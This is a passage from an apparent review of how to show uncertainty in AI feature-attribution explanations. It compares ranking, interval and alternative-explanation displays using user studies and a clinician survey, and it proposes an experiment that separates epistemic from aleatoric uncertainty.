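Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are better for both understanding and trust, but the second row, which is the best test of understanding, shows no gain. The smaller error in the first row could mean that people stayed closer to a model that was usually better than they were. The types of explanation also did not differ significantly from one another, so the claim that ranges beat the alternatives is stronger than the data support.

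### What to put on the screen

Take models A and B again, which compute f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ and agree at (1, 1). If they are equally plausible, a designer could show:

| Display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Ranking | x₁ and x₂ tied |
| Intervals | 0 to 1 for each feature |
| Alternative explanations | Half the models use only x₁, and half use only x₂ |
| No explanation | The prediction and the input values |

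A ranking is quick to read, and in the wine study, plain bars did no worse than bars with ranges. But *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that feature-importance explanations rarely lead to appropriate reliance, and in the house-price study, importance scores had no significant effect on any outcome.

Intervals show the user when a bar could be much longer or shorter than it looks. Löfström and colleagues shade the interval on each bar in Calibrated Explanations, and in one of their examples the weight for sodium could be either rather low or rather high. But the user studies found slower decisions, misreadings and no gain in accuracy. These studies mostly tested uncertainty about inputs or predictions, so they don't show whether people can use an interval that reflects sampling error or disagreement between models.

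Only the list of alternatives shows that x₁ and x₂ are substitutes, which someone needs to know before acting on either feature. But it also gives people more to read, and one person in the wine interviews already found the bars with ranges "too much information". There seems to be no controlled test of this display for attributions. The closest evidence is that many doctors say they want to see alternative answers when a case is ambiguous.

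The case for withholding an explanation is that wrong ones can persuade people. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants' confidence in incorrect predictions tended to rise as the model gave more explanation. But withholding explanations only when the model is uncertain would still show them for predictions that are confidently wrong. The egRUE study by Wang and colleagues included such predictions. Five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing uncertainty scores, and they still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding explanations of the uncertainty had mixed effects on the experts' confidence when predictions were wrong but confident. The study was tiny and had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores helped.

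Giving people the underlying evidence may be more useful than any of these displays. Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to use a language model's verdict on a claim or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and some saw neither, but everyone could open the two source documents. In every condition, participants found the documents most useful. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more, and those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent.

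On this evidence, a reasonable default is to rank the features, leave them tied where their order is uncertain, and show intervals on request. If the sampled explanations fall into a few distinct groups and the user will act on particular features, the display should list those groups. When the prediction itself is doubtful, the display should give most prominence to the original data. These recommendations are judgements from indirect evidence, since no experiment has compared all four displays.

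### Can people use the two kinds of uncertainty?

A display could also separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The best sign that people would want this comes from *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 136 US clinicians about an AI system that prescribes drugs and refers doubtful cases to them. In one scenario several treatments were reasonable (aleatoric uncertainty), and in the other the system had seen too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty). The survey described both without using the technical terms.

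| What the clinician wants to see | Several reasonable treatments | Too few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Clinical data with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Most respondents (59.8 per cent) said that the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches. These are stated preferences, mostly from one hospital system, and do not show that anyone would make better decisions if shown the distinction.

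An experiment could test this by making the right response depend on the kind of uncertainty. The experimenters would train a diagnostic model without one group of patients, which creates epistemic uncertainty, and give it only a coarse version of an important measurement for another group, which creates aleatoric uncertainty. They would match the two sets of cases on the model's confidence score and accuracy. Participants could accept the diagnosis, override it, or pay for help. The useful help would be a specialist's opinion for the unfamiliar patients and a more precise measurement for the others.

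One group of participants would see a single uncertainty score. A second would also see a plain description, such as "the model has seen few patients like this" or "patients with these readings often have different diagnoses". A third would see the same descriptions assigned at random. If people can use the split, the second group should buy the right kind of help more often than the other two and make more correct decisions for the same money. RSR should rise without RAIR falling. If the random descriptions worked just as well, the descriptions would have helped only by making people more careful.

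Such an experiment needs far more data than five experts can supply. It would take about 390 independent decisions per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in how often people override wrong advice, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Several decisions by one person provide less information than the same number by different people. If the true descriptions helped, the experimenters could repeat the test with descriptions based on a model's own estimates of each kind of uncertainty. If the benefit then disappeared, the problem would be the estimates rather than people's ability to use the descriptions.
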